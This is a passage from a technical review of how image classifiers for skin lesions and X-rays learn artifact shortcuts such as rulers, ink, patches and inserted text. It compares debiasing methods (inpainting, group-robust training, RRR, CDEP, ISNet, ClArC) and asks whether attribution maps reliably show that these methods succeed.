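They collected 21,804 ISIC images. Coloured patches, which they identify as colour calibration charts, appeared in 46% of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. To debias the classifier, they used a second neural network to paint over the patches in the training images with realistic skin, then retrained the classifier. They tested the original and retrained classifiers by painting patches out of benign test images and by inserting patches into 361 malignant ones, leaving out images where the patch would have covered part of the lesion.

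| Test | Vanilla | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis changes when a patch is removed from a benign image | 21.1% | 0.6% |
| Diagnosis changes when a patch is added to a malignant image | 69.5% | 33.5% |
| Malignant lesions detected without a patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant lesions detected with a patch | 19.1% | 51.2% |

Retraining almost eliminated the shortcut according to the removal test, but in the insertion test, adding a patch still changed the diagnosis of a third of the malignant lesions. To check whether the patches had only covered something important, Nauta and colleagues painted skin over the same areas. This had little effect, so the patches themselves must have changed the diagnoses.

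They suggest that the retrained classifier behaved unpredictably because its new training images contained no patches. This is plausible because they retrained only the last layers. The earlier layers came from a network pre-trained on other images and could presumably still respond to a colourful oval, and the last layers had no examples from which to learn to ignore that response. Pewton and colleagues' classifier had the same weakness, since it was trained on images without dark corners and still reacted to them.

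The painting may also have created a new artifact, since only benign training images contained painted areas. When Nauta and colleagues painted over random areas of test images without patches, the share of malignant lesions detected fell from 86.8% to 79.3% for the retrained classifier and from 90.2% to 87.0% for the vanilla one. They saw no strong sign that the retrained classifier used painted areas as a shortcut, but a weak shortcut would explain its larger drop.

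The retrained classifier made its worst mistakes on malignant lesions with patches. The dataset contained no such images until the researchers made them, so anyone checking maps of the original test images could easily have missed the remaining problem.

### Training for the worst-performing group

*Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* leaves the artifacts in the training images and changes how much each group of images counts. A group consists of images with the same diagnosis and the same combination of seven artifacts, such as benign lesions with a ruler and dark corners. There are 2⁷ × 2 = 256 possible groups, of which more than 90 occurred in the training data. Instead of the average error over all images, group-robust training, here a method called GroupDRO, minimises the average error of the worst group:

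minimise over θ: max over g of (average error in group g)

where θ stands for the network's parameters.

Suppose a rule based on the ruler in an image is right for 90% of images, with an error of 0.1, and wrong for the other 10%, with an error of 2.3. Its average error is 0.32, so ordinary training selects it over a rule based on the lesion that has an error of 0.5 on every image. Group-robust training instead selects the lesion rule, whose worst-group error is 0.5, compared with 2.3 for the ruler rule.

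The researchers trained and tested on melanomas and benign lesions from ISIC 2019, using trap sets. At the strongest setting, the correlation with malignancy reversed from 0.352 in training to −0.335 in the test for rulers, and from 0.360 to −0.438 for dark corners. It did not reverse for patches, which were associated with benign lesions in both sets. Classifiers had labeled the artifacts in most of the images, so some images must have been in the wrong group.

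They also tried a second form of debiasing that changes only the test images. It replaces everything outside the lesion with random coloured noise and enlarges the lesion to fill the picture.

| Training | AUC on original trap test | AUC with background replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.58 | just over 0.72 |
| Group-robust | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Group-robust training clearly helped, and the researchers repeated it ten times with different random seeds and data splits. Choosing its settings with information from the test distribution raised the AUC to 0.77, but a developer would not have that information. When the training data were only weakly biased, group-robust training lowered the AUC, as expected if it stopped the network from using shortcuts that still worked.

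The other column affects how to interpret a shift in the maps. The ordinary network reached 0.72 without retraining once the lesion's surroundings could no longer skew its predictions, so it must already have learned a good deal about lesions that the artifacts were overriding. If its maps moved to the lesion after group-robust training, the network may have given more weight to features it already had rather than learned a new way to diagnose.

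The group-robust network also gained from the new background, by 0.06 compared with about 0.14 for the ordinary network, so it was probably still using something outside the lesion, though less than the ordinary network was. The comparison is not exact, because the procedure also enlarges the lesion and removes information about its size.

### Maps that moved from ruler to lesion

In their earlier work, Bissoto, Valle and Avila had given up on attribution maps for this task because guided backpropagation failed on their complex network and Grad-CAM was too coarse. They chose images with an artifact and looked at which other images the network represented most similarly. The network seemed to group images by oval outlines rather than by dark corners or ink as such. These outlines could come from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a large lesion. If so, a map's highlighted area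 could move from a dark corner to the edge of a mole while the network was still using the same oval detector.

*Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* uses Score-CAM, which has the same coarse resolution as Grad-CAM, to compare a group-robust network with an ordinary network trained from the same random seed, at the strongest level of bias. The paper shows maps for three malignant lesions and calls them "cherry-picked". In two of them, the bright area moves from the artifact to the lesion and the diagnosis becomes correct. In the third, it moves the other way. The researchers report seeing the first pattern often and the second considerably less often, but they give no counts.

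The hand-picked examples come from malignant images that at least one of the networks had misclassified and in which a map highlighted an artifact. Selecting examples by hand can produce apparent shifts by itself. The informative claim is that shifts towards the lesion outnumbered shifts away from it, and assessing that claim requires the counts.

The choice of malignant lesions is also puzzling. Rulers were associated with melanoma in the training set, so relying on them should have helped the network diagnose melanomas beside rulers and caused errors on benign lesions beside rulers. The ordinary network may have misclassified these melanomas for some other reason, such as another artifact in the same picture or a particular style of ruler. The researchers say that the shift to the lesion caused the correct predictions, but they did not test this by removing the rulers from those images.

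### The same networks on outside data

The researchers then tested their networks on four other skin image datasets, without deliberately reversing the artifacts. Group-robust training helped on PH2, a set of 200 dermoscopic images, regardless of how strong the training bias was. It helped on the ordinary clinical photographs in Derm7pt only when the training bias was strong, and it did not help on Derm7pt's dermoscopic images. Adding background replacement improved results on PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone photographs, but worsened them on the other three datasets.

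The researchers looked for artifacts in each dataset to explain this pattern. PH2 has dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 has ink, and both artifacts were common enough in training for the networks to learn to ignore them. Derm7pt has few dark corners and a different style of ruler. The researchers conclude that the networks learned to avoid a known set of artifacts rather than to prefer clinically meaningful features in general. This explanation fits most of the results, but not the improvement on Derm7pt's clinical photographs. The researchers also arrived at it after seeing the results, and four datasets are too few to test it.

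The failure of background replacement is harder to interpret. The researchers doubt that the random noise confused the networks, because the same noise had helped on ISIC images. They think it more likely that the networks had been using other cues in the background, which made their scores on the unaltered images too optimistic. Inaccurate lesion outlines could also have contributed, since a segmentation network drew them wherever no expert outline was available.

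In either case, maps that moved from rulers to lesions on the trap test did not predict a general improvement elsewhere.

### A borderline case: maps that shape the training data

In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) used maps to prepare the training images but not in the training objective. They wanted a melanoma classifier that ignores the colour of the surrounding skin. To locate the lesions, they combined maps from a vanilla model, made with integrated gradients and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. They turned the brightest 40% of pixels in the combined map into a mask and cleaned up its shape. Then they made a copy of each training image, replacing the skin outside the mask with synthetic skin of another tone, and trained a new network on the originals and the copies.

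Attia and Mukherjee trained on HAM10000, where many images have a ruler in the upper right corner, and the vanilla model's maps highlighted it. So before making the masks, they set all relevance in that corner of each map to zero, an area 30% of the image's height by 40% of its width, or 12% of the image.

A map edited in this way cannot show whether a network uses the ruler. The paper describes the blanking only as a step in making masks and does not state whether the evaluation maps were also edited. If they were, the ruler's relevance is zero by construction, and the blank corner makes any two maps look more alike. Unedited maps could have shown how the ruler's relevance changed, but the paper reports no figure for that corner. The study therefore provides no evidence from maps that the new network relies less on rulers.

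Its evidence about the background is better. Attia and Mukherjee gave 150 lesions six different skin tones and counted how often the diagnosis changed. The rate fell from 19.8% for the vanilla model to 5.4% for the new one. Because the masks exclude the ruler's corner, replacing the background should also remove the ruler, so some of the changes in diagnosis may be unrelated to skin tone. The variation in melanoma probability across the six tones is a better measure of skin tone's effect, since none of the six versions should contain the ruler. It fell by about half, from 0.250 to 0.123.

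The new network was trained on images made by the same procedure as these test images, which probably gave it an advantage. On 100 real images of darker skin, its accuracy was 66%, compared with 64% for the vanilla model. A third network, trained with random backgrounds instead of realistic skin tones, did as well as the new one on the artificial test images, so the benefit came from varying the background rather than from the particular skin tones.

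The evaluation maps give mixed evidence. On 120 images, Grad-CAM++ maps from before and after a background change had a similarity of 0.842 for the new network and 0.720 for the vanilla model. But on unaltered images, the share of relevance inside the lesion was lower for the new network, at 0.44 compared with 0.55. Such a shift would usually suggest that debiasing had made the classifier worse, although its diagnoses had become much less sensitive to the background. Attia and Mukherjee acknowledge this and base their argument on the stability of the diagnosis.

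The way the training data were made could explain the greater similarity, because the network was trained to give the same answer when everything outside the mask changed. It does not explain the lower share in the lesion, so that result is more informative.

### How much of the evidence is measured

Most of the behavioural results in these studies are measurements, while much of the evidence from maps consists of illustrations.

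| Debiasing step | Maps compared | How chosen | Behavioural result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops of tissue images | LRP, whole test set | No selection | AUC up 5%, possibly calculated from the maps |
| Adversarial unlearning of ink | Plain gradients, number not given | No rule given | AUC with ink: 0.902 to 0.957 |
| Painting out coloured patches | None | – | Changes after insertion: 69.5% to 33.5% |
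| Group-robust training | Score-CAM, three shown | By hand | Trap test AUC: 0.58 to 0.68 |
| Replacing the background in training images | Grad-CAM++, 120 images for similarity | No rule given | Changes after a new background: 19.8% to 5.4% |

Individual maps in which the highlighting moves from ink or a ruler to the lesion show that such shifts occur, but not how often. Only the tissue study and *CAMEO* average their maps over many images. The tissue study found the expected shift but may have no independent measure of the networks' behaviour to compare it with. *CAMEO* has such a measure, but its maps showed the share of relevance in the lesion falling as behaviour improved. None of the five studies reports both artifact relevance and the effect of removing the artifact for the same networks and images, so they cannot establish whether the two decrease together.

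## What maps show when debiasing penalises attribution or edits concepts

Some debiasing methods penalise relevance attributed to the artifact during training, and others edit or penalise the network's internal representation of the artifact. Two studies of these methods report both artifact relevance and accuracy on images with the artifact inserted for the same networks, so their results show how often the two measures agree.

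### Penalising gradients on the artifact

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised the gradient at pixels that a user had marked as irrelevant. Their method is known as RRR. Apart from a standard term that discourages large weights, its loss is

Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, where ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k for image n and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class. In the second term, Aₙᵢ is 1 if the user marked pixel i of image n and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Ross and colleagues also considered forcing gradients to be large on relevant pixels, but decided against it because those gradients should be small when the classifier is already confident.

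They tested the idea on 5 by 5 pixel images that two rules could classify equally well. One rule was that the four corners had the same colour, and the other was that three pixels in the top row all had different colours. The network learned the corner rule every time. With a penalty on the corners it learned the top-row rule instead, and with weaker penalties it used a mixture of the two. When they penalised both, accuracy fell to chance.

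They also put a grey square in one corner of images of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit in training but was random in the test, which lowered an ordinary network's test accuracy from 96% to 55%. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) repeated this kind of test with another network. RRR raised accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8%, matching the accuracy of training without the squares. A penalty on gradients can therefore change a network's predictions as well as its maps.

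The evidence from skin images is much weaker. In the same study, accuracy with RRR rose from 93.0% to 94.2% on ISIC images with coloured patches and fell from 88.4% to 88.1% on those without. Patches accompany benign lesions in this dataset, so using them as a shortcut would not cause errors on the images that have them.

### Penalising the contribution of a region

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the gradient with a score called contextual decomposition. At every layer, this method splits the network's values into a part β that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a remainder, and carries both forward to the output. Their training method, CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalization), minimises

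cross-entropy + λ Σᵢ Σ_S |β(xᵢ, S) − target|

where S is a group of pixels in image xᵢ, such as a patch, and the target for an artifact is zero. RRR has to compute the gradient of a gradient during training. CDEP doesn't, so it needs less memory.

Rieger and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on ISIC images, including some with coloured patches. On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 for the standard model and 0.89 with CDEP. On all test images, it was 0.93 for the standard model and 0.94 with CDEP. A network trained only on images without patches scored 0.88 on test images without patches and 0.93 on all test images. The gains from CDEP are small, and they do not measure how much the network relies on patches, because no test put a patch beside a malignant lesion. Nauta and colleagues found most of the remaining shortcut in images with that combination.

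RRR did badly in this comparison, with an AUC of 0.75 on images without patches. Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalising gradients hinders learning relevant features. But because of memory limits, they had to train RRR on small batches and could not search widely for good settings, so the poor result may be due more to the settings than to RRR itself.

Grad-CAM, which was used to check CDEP but not in training, gave the patches less importance with CDEP in the examples shown, all of which are correctly classified images. Only the fully connected layers were trained, so the networks trained with and without CDEP produced identical feature maps, and their Grad-CAM maps could differ only in how those feature maps were weighted.

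### Penalising relevance in the background

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, put LRP maps into the loss. They call the resulting classifier an ISNet (implicit segmentation neural network), and its loss is

(1 − P)·L_class + P·(w₁L₁ + w₂L₂)

L_class is the ordinary classification error, and P, w₁ and w₂ set the balance between the terms. L₁ penalises background relevance. The software makes an LRP map for every class, takes absolute values and divides them by the average relevance inside a foreground mask, which might cover the lungs. It then combines the scaled background values into one score r, giving the highest values extra weight. With the usual settings, the penalty is ln(1 + r).

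Because L₁ is relative, a network could also lower it by inflating the foreground relevance. L₂ limits this with a penalty that is zero while the total foreground relevance stays within a preset range and rises quadratically outside it.

Training time grows with the number of classes because each class needs its own map. In Faster ISNet, Bassi and colleagues avoid this by penalising only one or two combined maps per image. Neither version needs masks or maps after training.

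The choice of LRP rule mattered. Bassi and colleagues used the epsilon rule, with the zᴮ rule in the first layer. In preliminary experiments with the gamma and alpha-beta rules, the penalty did not make the network ignore the background. The alpha-beta result fits Sixt and colleagues' finding that maps made with that rule can be almost independent of the later layers. A penalty on such maps would have little effect on how those layers use the background.

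To test the ISNet, they added a triangle, circle or square to the background of each training image, with a different shape for each class. They then tested the networks on images with the matching shape, with no shape, and with the shape for a wrong class. The table shows results for chest X-rays labelled normal, pneumonia or COVID-19. The score is macro F1, where 1 is perfect. It combines the share of a classifier's positive calls that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, averaged over the classes.

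| Training method | Shapes as in training | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 |
| Second network erases the background first | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 |
| ISNet | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Same penalty on gradient times input | 0.542 | 0.544 | 0.417 |
| RRR | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.219 |

The shapes made no difference to the ISNet. On photographs of dogs, too, it stayed at 0.548 when the shapes became misleading, while the standard network fell from 0.926 to 0.071. A standard network trained on dogs without any shapes scored 0.556, so ignoring the background barely lowered the ISNet's score. These results are strong evidence about the networks' behaviour, and they don't depend on interpreting an attribution map.

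The next test used X-rays without added shapes. The training images for different diagnoses came from different sources, so the background could reveal the diagnosis. The test images came from other hospitals and cities. The ISNet scored 0.773, compared with 0.645 for the method that erases the background, 0.550 for RRR and 0.546 for the standard network.

In a similar test on tuberculosis, the ISNet scored slightly lower than the standard network on images from the training sources (0.974 against more than 0.985) but much higher on images from elsewhere (0.738 against 0.566). A classifier that no longer relies on a shortcut should show this pattern. However, the penalty applies only to the area outside the lungs. If hospitals differ in exposure or contrast, that difference is also visible inside the lungs, where the ISNet can still use it.

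### Modelling the artifact as a direction

A layer of a network turns each image into a list of activations, which is a point in a high-dimensional space. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in that space that represents a concept, such as "ruler present". To find this CAV, researchers collect activations for images with and without rulers, fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups, and use the classifier's weights as the vector.

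Those weights can point in the wrong direction. Suppose one unit's activation is the ruler signal plus some noise, and a second unit's activation is the same noise alone. The best way to detect the ruler is to subtract the second activation from the first, so the weights are (1, −1). But adding a ruler changes only the first unit, so its true direction is (1, 0). An edit along (1, −1) would also change the second unit, which contains no ruler signal. Pahde and colleagues describe an alternative, the pattern-CAV, which uses the covariance between each activation and the ruler label and gives (1, 0) in this example.

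*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced a family of corrections based on CAVs under the name ClArC (class artifact compensation). Two of them use the same formula,

a′ = a + s·h

where a is the list of activations, h is the CAV and s is a strength chosen for each image. Augmentive ClArC (a-ClArC) applies it during further training. It sets s so that every image, whatever its class, looks to the later layers as if it contained the artifact. The artifact then no longer helps to tell the classes apart. Projective ClArC (p-ClArC) needs no training. It applies the formula whenever the classifier is used, and sets s so that every image looks as if it had no artifact. A reactive version does this only under certain conditions, for example when the CAV indicates that the artifact is present.

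*From Hope to Safety* (2023) added a third method, RR-ClArC, which carries the idea of RRR over to activations. Its penalty is

(∇f(a) · h)²

This is the squared rate at which the class score f changes as the activations move along the CAV. All the ClArC methods need only a label for whether each image contains the artifact, while RRR, CDEP and ISNet need a mask.

CAVs also provide a measure of reliance called TCAV, which is the fraction of images with the artifact for which moving along the CAV raises the class score. A value of 0.5 means no consistent effect, so researchers often report the distance from 0.5.

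### When the map was the training target

After training that penalises relevance on the artifact, a clean map is only weak evidence that the classifier stopped using the artifact. Ross and colleagues justify RRR on the condition that explanations "faithfully describe a model's underlying behavior", in which case constraining the explanations also constrains the behaviour. A clean map cannot show that this condition holds, because the map would look the same if the network satisfied the penalty while still using the artifact. Maps can change while predictions stay the same, and *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* concludes that penalties of this kind come with no guarantee.

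A variant of the two-input network shows how this can happen. Let

output = L + 4 − 4·ReLU(1 − 2A)

With lesion and artifact both present (L = A = 1), the output is 5, as in the vanilla network. The ReLU unit is off at this point, so a small change to A has no effect, and both the gradient on the artifact and any penalty on that gradient are zero. Yet removing the artifact lowers the output from 5 to 1, a drop of 4 compared with 3 in the vanilla network, so this network relies on the artifact more. RRR cannot detect this because it computes gradients only at the training images, not at points between an image with the artifact and one without.

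Training with one attribution method and evaluating with another helps less when the two are closely related. Gradient times input is zero wherever the gradient is zero, and the basic LRP rule amounts to gradient times input in ReLU networks. The other LRP rules also miss the artifact in this example, because a switched-off unit has no relevance to pass on. All of these methods assign 1 to the lesion, 0 to the artifact and the remaining 4 to the constant. Occlusion and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline each assign 4 to the artifact, so either would expose the problem.

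In real networks, related attribution methods do not always perform similarly. Bassi and colleagues trained one version of their network with gradient times input in place of LRP. The two versions did about equally well on dog photographs, where the network had 19 layers. On X-rays with misleading shapes, where it had 121 layers, the gradient version scored 0.417 and the LRP version 0.775. The researchers attribute this gap to the noisy gradients of very deep networks.

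In Pahde and colleagues' example from heart recordings, the artifact was noise in the first second. After RRR, the share of LRP relevance on that second rose from 0.48 to 0.57, even though the noise caused fewer false alarms. So penalising gradients with RRR does not automatically lower LRP relevance on the artifact, and a drop is some evidence that the network has changed.

Bassi and colleagues argue that training networks on Grad-CAM maps can produce maps with a clean background while the background still influences the output. Even the map cells over the lungs can carry information from the background. In their tests, the network trained this way was among those most easily misled by the shapes. On the dog photographs, its score fell from 0.935 to 0.100.

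The same circularity affects measures based on CAVs. *From Hope to Safety* reports that RR-ClArC gave the best TCAV values and attributes this to the method's penalty, which acts on the same derivative that TCAV uses.

### Text inserted into skin images

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, compared four of these methods on three networks. They inserted the words "Clever Hans" into 10% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, varying the text's size, position and rotation, so the text became a sign of melanoma. After training the networks on all eight classes of lesion, they corrected them by retraining only the last dense layers for 10 epochs, though P-ClArC itself needs no retraining. They measured the share of LRP relevance on the text, and accuracy on a poisoned test set with the text in every image. All figures in the table are percentages.

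| Method | VGG-16: relevance | VGG-16: poisoned accuracy | ResNet-18: relevance | ResNet-18: poisoned accuracy | EfficientNet-B0: relevance | EfficientNet-B0: poisoned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 76.3 | 19.1 | 37.6 | 35.6 | 63.9 | 30.2 |
| RRR | 12.0 | 32.4 | 16.9 | 75.7 | 24.6 | 65.9 |
| CDEP | 78.4 | 18.9 | 22.2 | 59.4 | – | – |
| p-ClArC | 76.1 | 19.1 | 33.6 | 34.4 | 62.5 | 29.8 |
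| a-ClArC | 75.5 | 21.0 | 38.4 | 45.3 | 65.6 | 79.4 |

In several cases, the attribution maps and poisoned accuracy changed together. With RRR, relevance on the text fell by more than half in ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, and poisoned accuracy more than doubled. Where p-ClArC hardly changed the maps, accuracy also stayed about the same.

In two cases, the maps alone would give the wrong impression of how well the correction worked. In VGG-16, RRR cut the relevance from 76.3% to 12.0%, the lowest figure in the table, which would make it look like the most successful correction. But poisoned accuracy rose only from 19.1% to 32.4%, compared with 85.4% without the text, so the text still caused errors on most images. In EfficientNet-B0, a-ClArC raised relevance slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%, which would suggest that the correction had failed, but poisoned accuracy rose from 30.2% to 79.4%, the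 best result for any network.

Across the eleven corrected networks in the table, the correlation between the fall in relevance and the gain in poisoned accuracy is about 0.29, or 0.88 without these two cases. So the map is usually a fair guide in this experiment, but a reader cannot identify the exceptions from the map alone.

The same study also tested models that estimate a child's age from hand X-rays, with inserted text marking the youngest group. RRR worked well in VGG-16 this time, cutting relevance from 57.5% to 9.0% and raising poisoned accuracy from 13.6% to 58.5%. In EfficientNet-B0, a-ClArC cut relevance from 69.1% to 24.7% but raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%, the reverse of its result on skin images. Whether the maps overstate or understate the gain in accuracy therefore depends on the task, the method and the network.

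Real artifacts had smaller effects. Pahde and colleagues cut band-aids out of some skin images and pasted them into others, which lowered the accuracy of the vanilla VGG-16 from 80.1% to 71.5%. RRR reduced the relevance on band-aids from 45.5% to 14.3% and the loss of accuracy from 8.6 points to 3.6. Some of the remaining loss may be unavoidable, because a pasted band-aid can cover part of the lesion.

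They also used RRR to correct VGG-16 for skin markers, band-aids and rulers in turn, keeping the earlier penalties in place. Correcting for skin markers lowered relevance on band-aids, which had not yet been corrected for, from 45.5% to 35.0%. That relevance should have risen if the network had replaced one artifact with the other. The researchers found no new shortcuts but warn that some might appear if more of the network were retrained.

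### Black circles and timestamps

In their 2025 study, Pahde and colleagues inserted their microscope-like black circle into 20% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, and a timestamp into 10% of the diseased images in HyperKvasir, a set of photographs from inside the digestive tract. The table gives their ResNet50 results as fractions. Accuracy is again measured on test images that all contain the artifact.

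| Method | Circle: relevance | Circle: accuracy | Timestamp: relevance | Timestamp: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| RRR | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| P-ClArC | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.92 |

Every correction lowered relevance on the artifact and raised accuracy, but the size of the drop in relevance was much less informative than its direction. On the skin images, RR-ClArC raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.76, most of the way to the vanilla model's 0.87 on clean images, while relevance on the circle fell only from 0.55 to 0.42. Reactive P-ClArC reached the same relevance with an accuracy of 0.60. RRR nearly doubled accuracy but left relevance almost unchanged.

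On the digestive tract images, P-ClArC had the lowest artifact relevance (0.18, compared with 0.34 for RR-ClArC), but RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy. P-ClArC also lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.97 to 0.83, while RR-ClArC left it at 0.97. A developer who chose the method with the lowest artifact relevance would therefore have picked the classifier with lower accuracy, both overall and on clean images.

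The agreement was closer in VGG16, where Pahde and colleagues report that RRR lowered relevance on the circle from 0.45 to 0.05 and raised accuracy from 0.25 to 0.73. For the timestamp, relevance fell from 0.26 to 0.06 and accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.96. The method, artifacts and measures were the same as in ResNet50, so one network's results are a poor guide to how much another network's maps should change.

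The vision transformer is the clearest case of a correction that met its target but achieved little else. RR-ClArC reduced the sensitivity of the score along the CAV for the circle from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 0.27 to 0.31, presumably because the network could still detect the circle through other directions. Artifact relevance, which RR-ClArC does not penalise, fell only from 0.16 to 0.14, so it reflected the correction's limited effect better than the sensitivity did. With RRR, relevance fell to 0.07 and accuracy rose to 0.59.

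### Why relevance and accuracy disagree

For a-ClArC, Pahde and colleagues suggest that relevance stays high because the method encourages the network to develop other strategies without penalising the artifact. An artifact can also have relevance without affecting the diagnosis. Suppose the text adds 3 to the score of every class. If the scores are 7 for a benign mole and 5 for melanoma, they fall to 4 and 2 without the text, and the diagnosis stays the same. But in the map for the benign class, the text has 3 of the 7 units of relevance, or 43%. The cross-entropy error used in training depends only on differences between scores, so removing a contribution that all classes share would not reduce it.

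If this is what happened in EfficientNet-B0, maps that start from the log-odds of a class instead of its raw score should show much less relevance on the text. The study doesn't report such maps. The explanation also doesn't cover every case, since a-ClArC sharply reduced relevance in the same network on hand X-rays.

For VGG-16, they propose that the text signal was too strong and that retraining the last layers was not enough for the network to learn an alternative strategy. The first explanation is plausible, but the second is doubtful. The network classified 85.4% of clean images correctly after RRR, so it already had another strategy, which the text overrode.

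Part of the disagreement may come from using accuracy to measure reliance. Suppose the text adds 10 to the melanoma score, and the correct class normally leads melanoma by 3. If RRR cuts the text's effect to 4, it has removed 60% of the reliance, but the diagnosis still changes to melanoma and poisoned accuracy does not improve. Reporting the average change in the melanoma score alongside accuracy would show this partial success.

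The version of RRR in *Reveal to Revise* may also have contributed. To make training more stable, Pahde and colleagues replaced the squared gradient with

|∇f|·M / (‖∇f‖ ‖M‖)

where M is the mask of the artifact. This penalises the artifact's part of the gradient relative to the whole, so a network can reduce it by becoming more sensitive to everything else. In the two-input network, the gradient is 1 for the lesion and 4 for the artifact, and the penalty is 4/√17, or 0.97. Tripling the weight of h₁ changes the gradients to 5 and 6 and lowers the penalty to 6/√61, or 0.77, although the artifact's own gradient has grown. Artifact relevance is a share too, so it would fall along with the penalty.

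a-ClArC retrained only the last layers of EfficientNet-B0 and left its maps unchanged. This may also be because the maps respond too little to the later layers, as Sixt and colleagues found for some LRP rules. But RRR retrained the same layers and cut relevance from 63.9% to 24.6%, so the maps can respond to changes in those layers.

The black circle raises a different problem because its mask covers the whole artifact, while the networks of Pahde and colleagues responded mainly to the border. Any noise in the map that falls inside the mask also counts as artifact relevance, and a large mask includes a lot of noise. This could keep the figure for ResNet50 high even after the network has largely stopped using the circle. The noise does not always keep the figure high, however, since VGG16 reached 0.05 with the same artifact.

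P-ClArC combines low artifact relevance with mediocre accuracy because it edits a finished network. Pahde and colleagues point out that the network then has no chance to learn another way to diagnose. The edit can also harm valid features. In VGG16, P-ClArC cut relevance on the circle artifact from 0.45 to 0.21, but accuracy on clean skin images fell from 0.85 to 0.42. The reactive version had the same artifact relevance and kept clean accuracy at 0.84.

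## Artifacts that are unknown or have no fixed location

Researchers can calculate artifact relevance only for artifacts that someone has identified and outlined, so a low figure for rulers doesn't rule out reliance on other artifacts. Suppose a melanoma score of 10 consists of 4 from a ruler, 4 from ink and 2 from the lesion. If debiasing removes only the ruler's contribution, the ruler's share falls from 40% to 0 and the lesion's share rises from 20% to 33%. Both changes suggest that debiasing worked, but ink now supplies 67% of the score. Measuring relevance within an ink mask would reveal this, but only on images that contain ink.

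### Planted signals in hand and knee X-rays

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) examined whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user has not been told about. They trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone development (12,282 training images), to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4 (5,778 training images), and to recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class only. They then used the spurious score to confirm that some networks relied on this added signal and that others, the normal networks, did not.

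They made maps with the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. To compare maps they used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They interpret 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They calculated three measures:

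- **Known signal:** how closely the map of a network that uses the signal, for an image containing it, matches an ideal map that highlights only the signal. High values are good.
- **Unknown signal:** how similar the maps of a spurious and a normal network are for an image without the signal. High values are bad, because the maps then give no warning.
- **False alarm:** how similar the maps of the two networks are for an image with the signal. High values are bad, because the normal network then looks as suspicious as the spurious one. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map.

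The table gives the range for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients together, and guided backpropagation (GBP) separately.

| Measure | Method | Hand, tag | Knee, tag | Hand, blur | Knee, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Other three | 0.65–0.67 | 0.47–0.51 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Known signal | GBP | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Unknown signal | Other three | 0.35–0.39 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.22–0.27 |
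| Unknown signal | GBP | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| False alarm | Other three | 0.51–0.55 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.33–0.38 |
| False alarm | GBP | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Normal network against ideal map | Other three | 0.46–0.56 | 0.41–0.48 | – | – |
| Normal network against ideal map | GBP | 0.61 | 0.63 | – | – |

When the tag was in the picture and the network used it, the maps usually highlighted it. They hardly ever picked out the blur. (Another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on blurred hand X-rays, so the result for blur is less certain than the one for the tag.)

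False alarms, in which a map highlights a tag that the classifier ignores, matter most for judging a debiased classifier. In gradient maps of hand X-rays, similarity to the ideal tag-only map was 0.65 for networks that used the tag and 0.56 for networks that did not. For dog photographs, similarity was lower for networks that used the tag (0.71) than for those that did not (0.76). Debiasing may therefore succeed completely even if the tag's relevance in the map falls only slightly.

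Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps do not reveal an unknown signal, but their numbers are a little more ambiguous. Apart from guided backpropagation, the methods scored between 0.22 and 0.39 on the X-rays, so the maps of spurious and normal networks did differ on images without the signal. But a developer with a single network has nothing to compare its maps with. Margeloiu and colleagues found that retraining with another random seed also changes the maps, and Adebayo and colleagues' tables don't include a comparison between two normal networks, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the shortcut.

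The researchers tested two other kinds of explanation. For TCAV, a radiologist marked the finger joints, wrist and other regions that doctors use to judge bone age. When the researchers tested the tag or stripes as concepts, TCAV detected reliance on them and raised few false alarms. When they tested only the clinical concepts, they could not distinguish the spurious networks from the normal ones. An automated version that cuts images into segments and treats each as a possible concept isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

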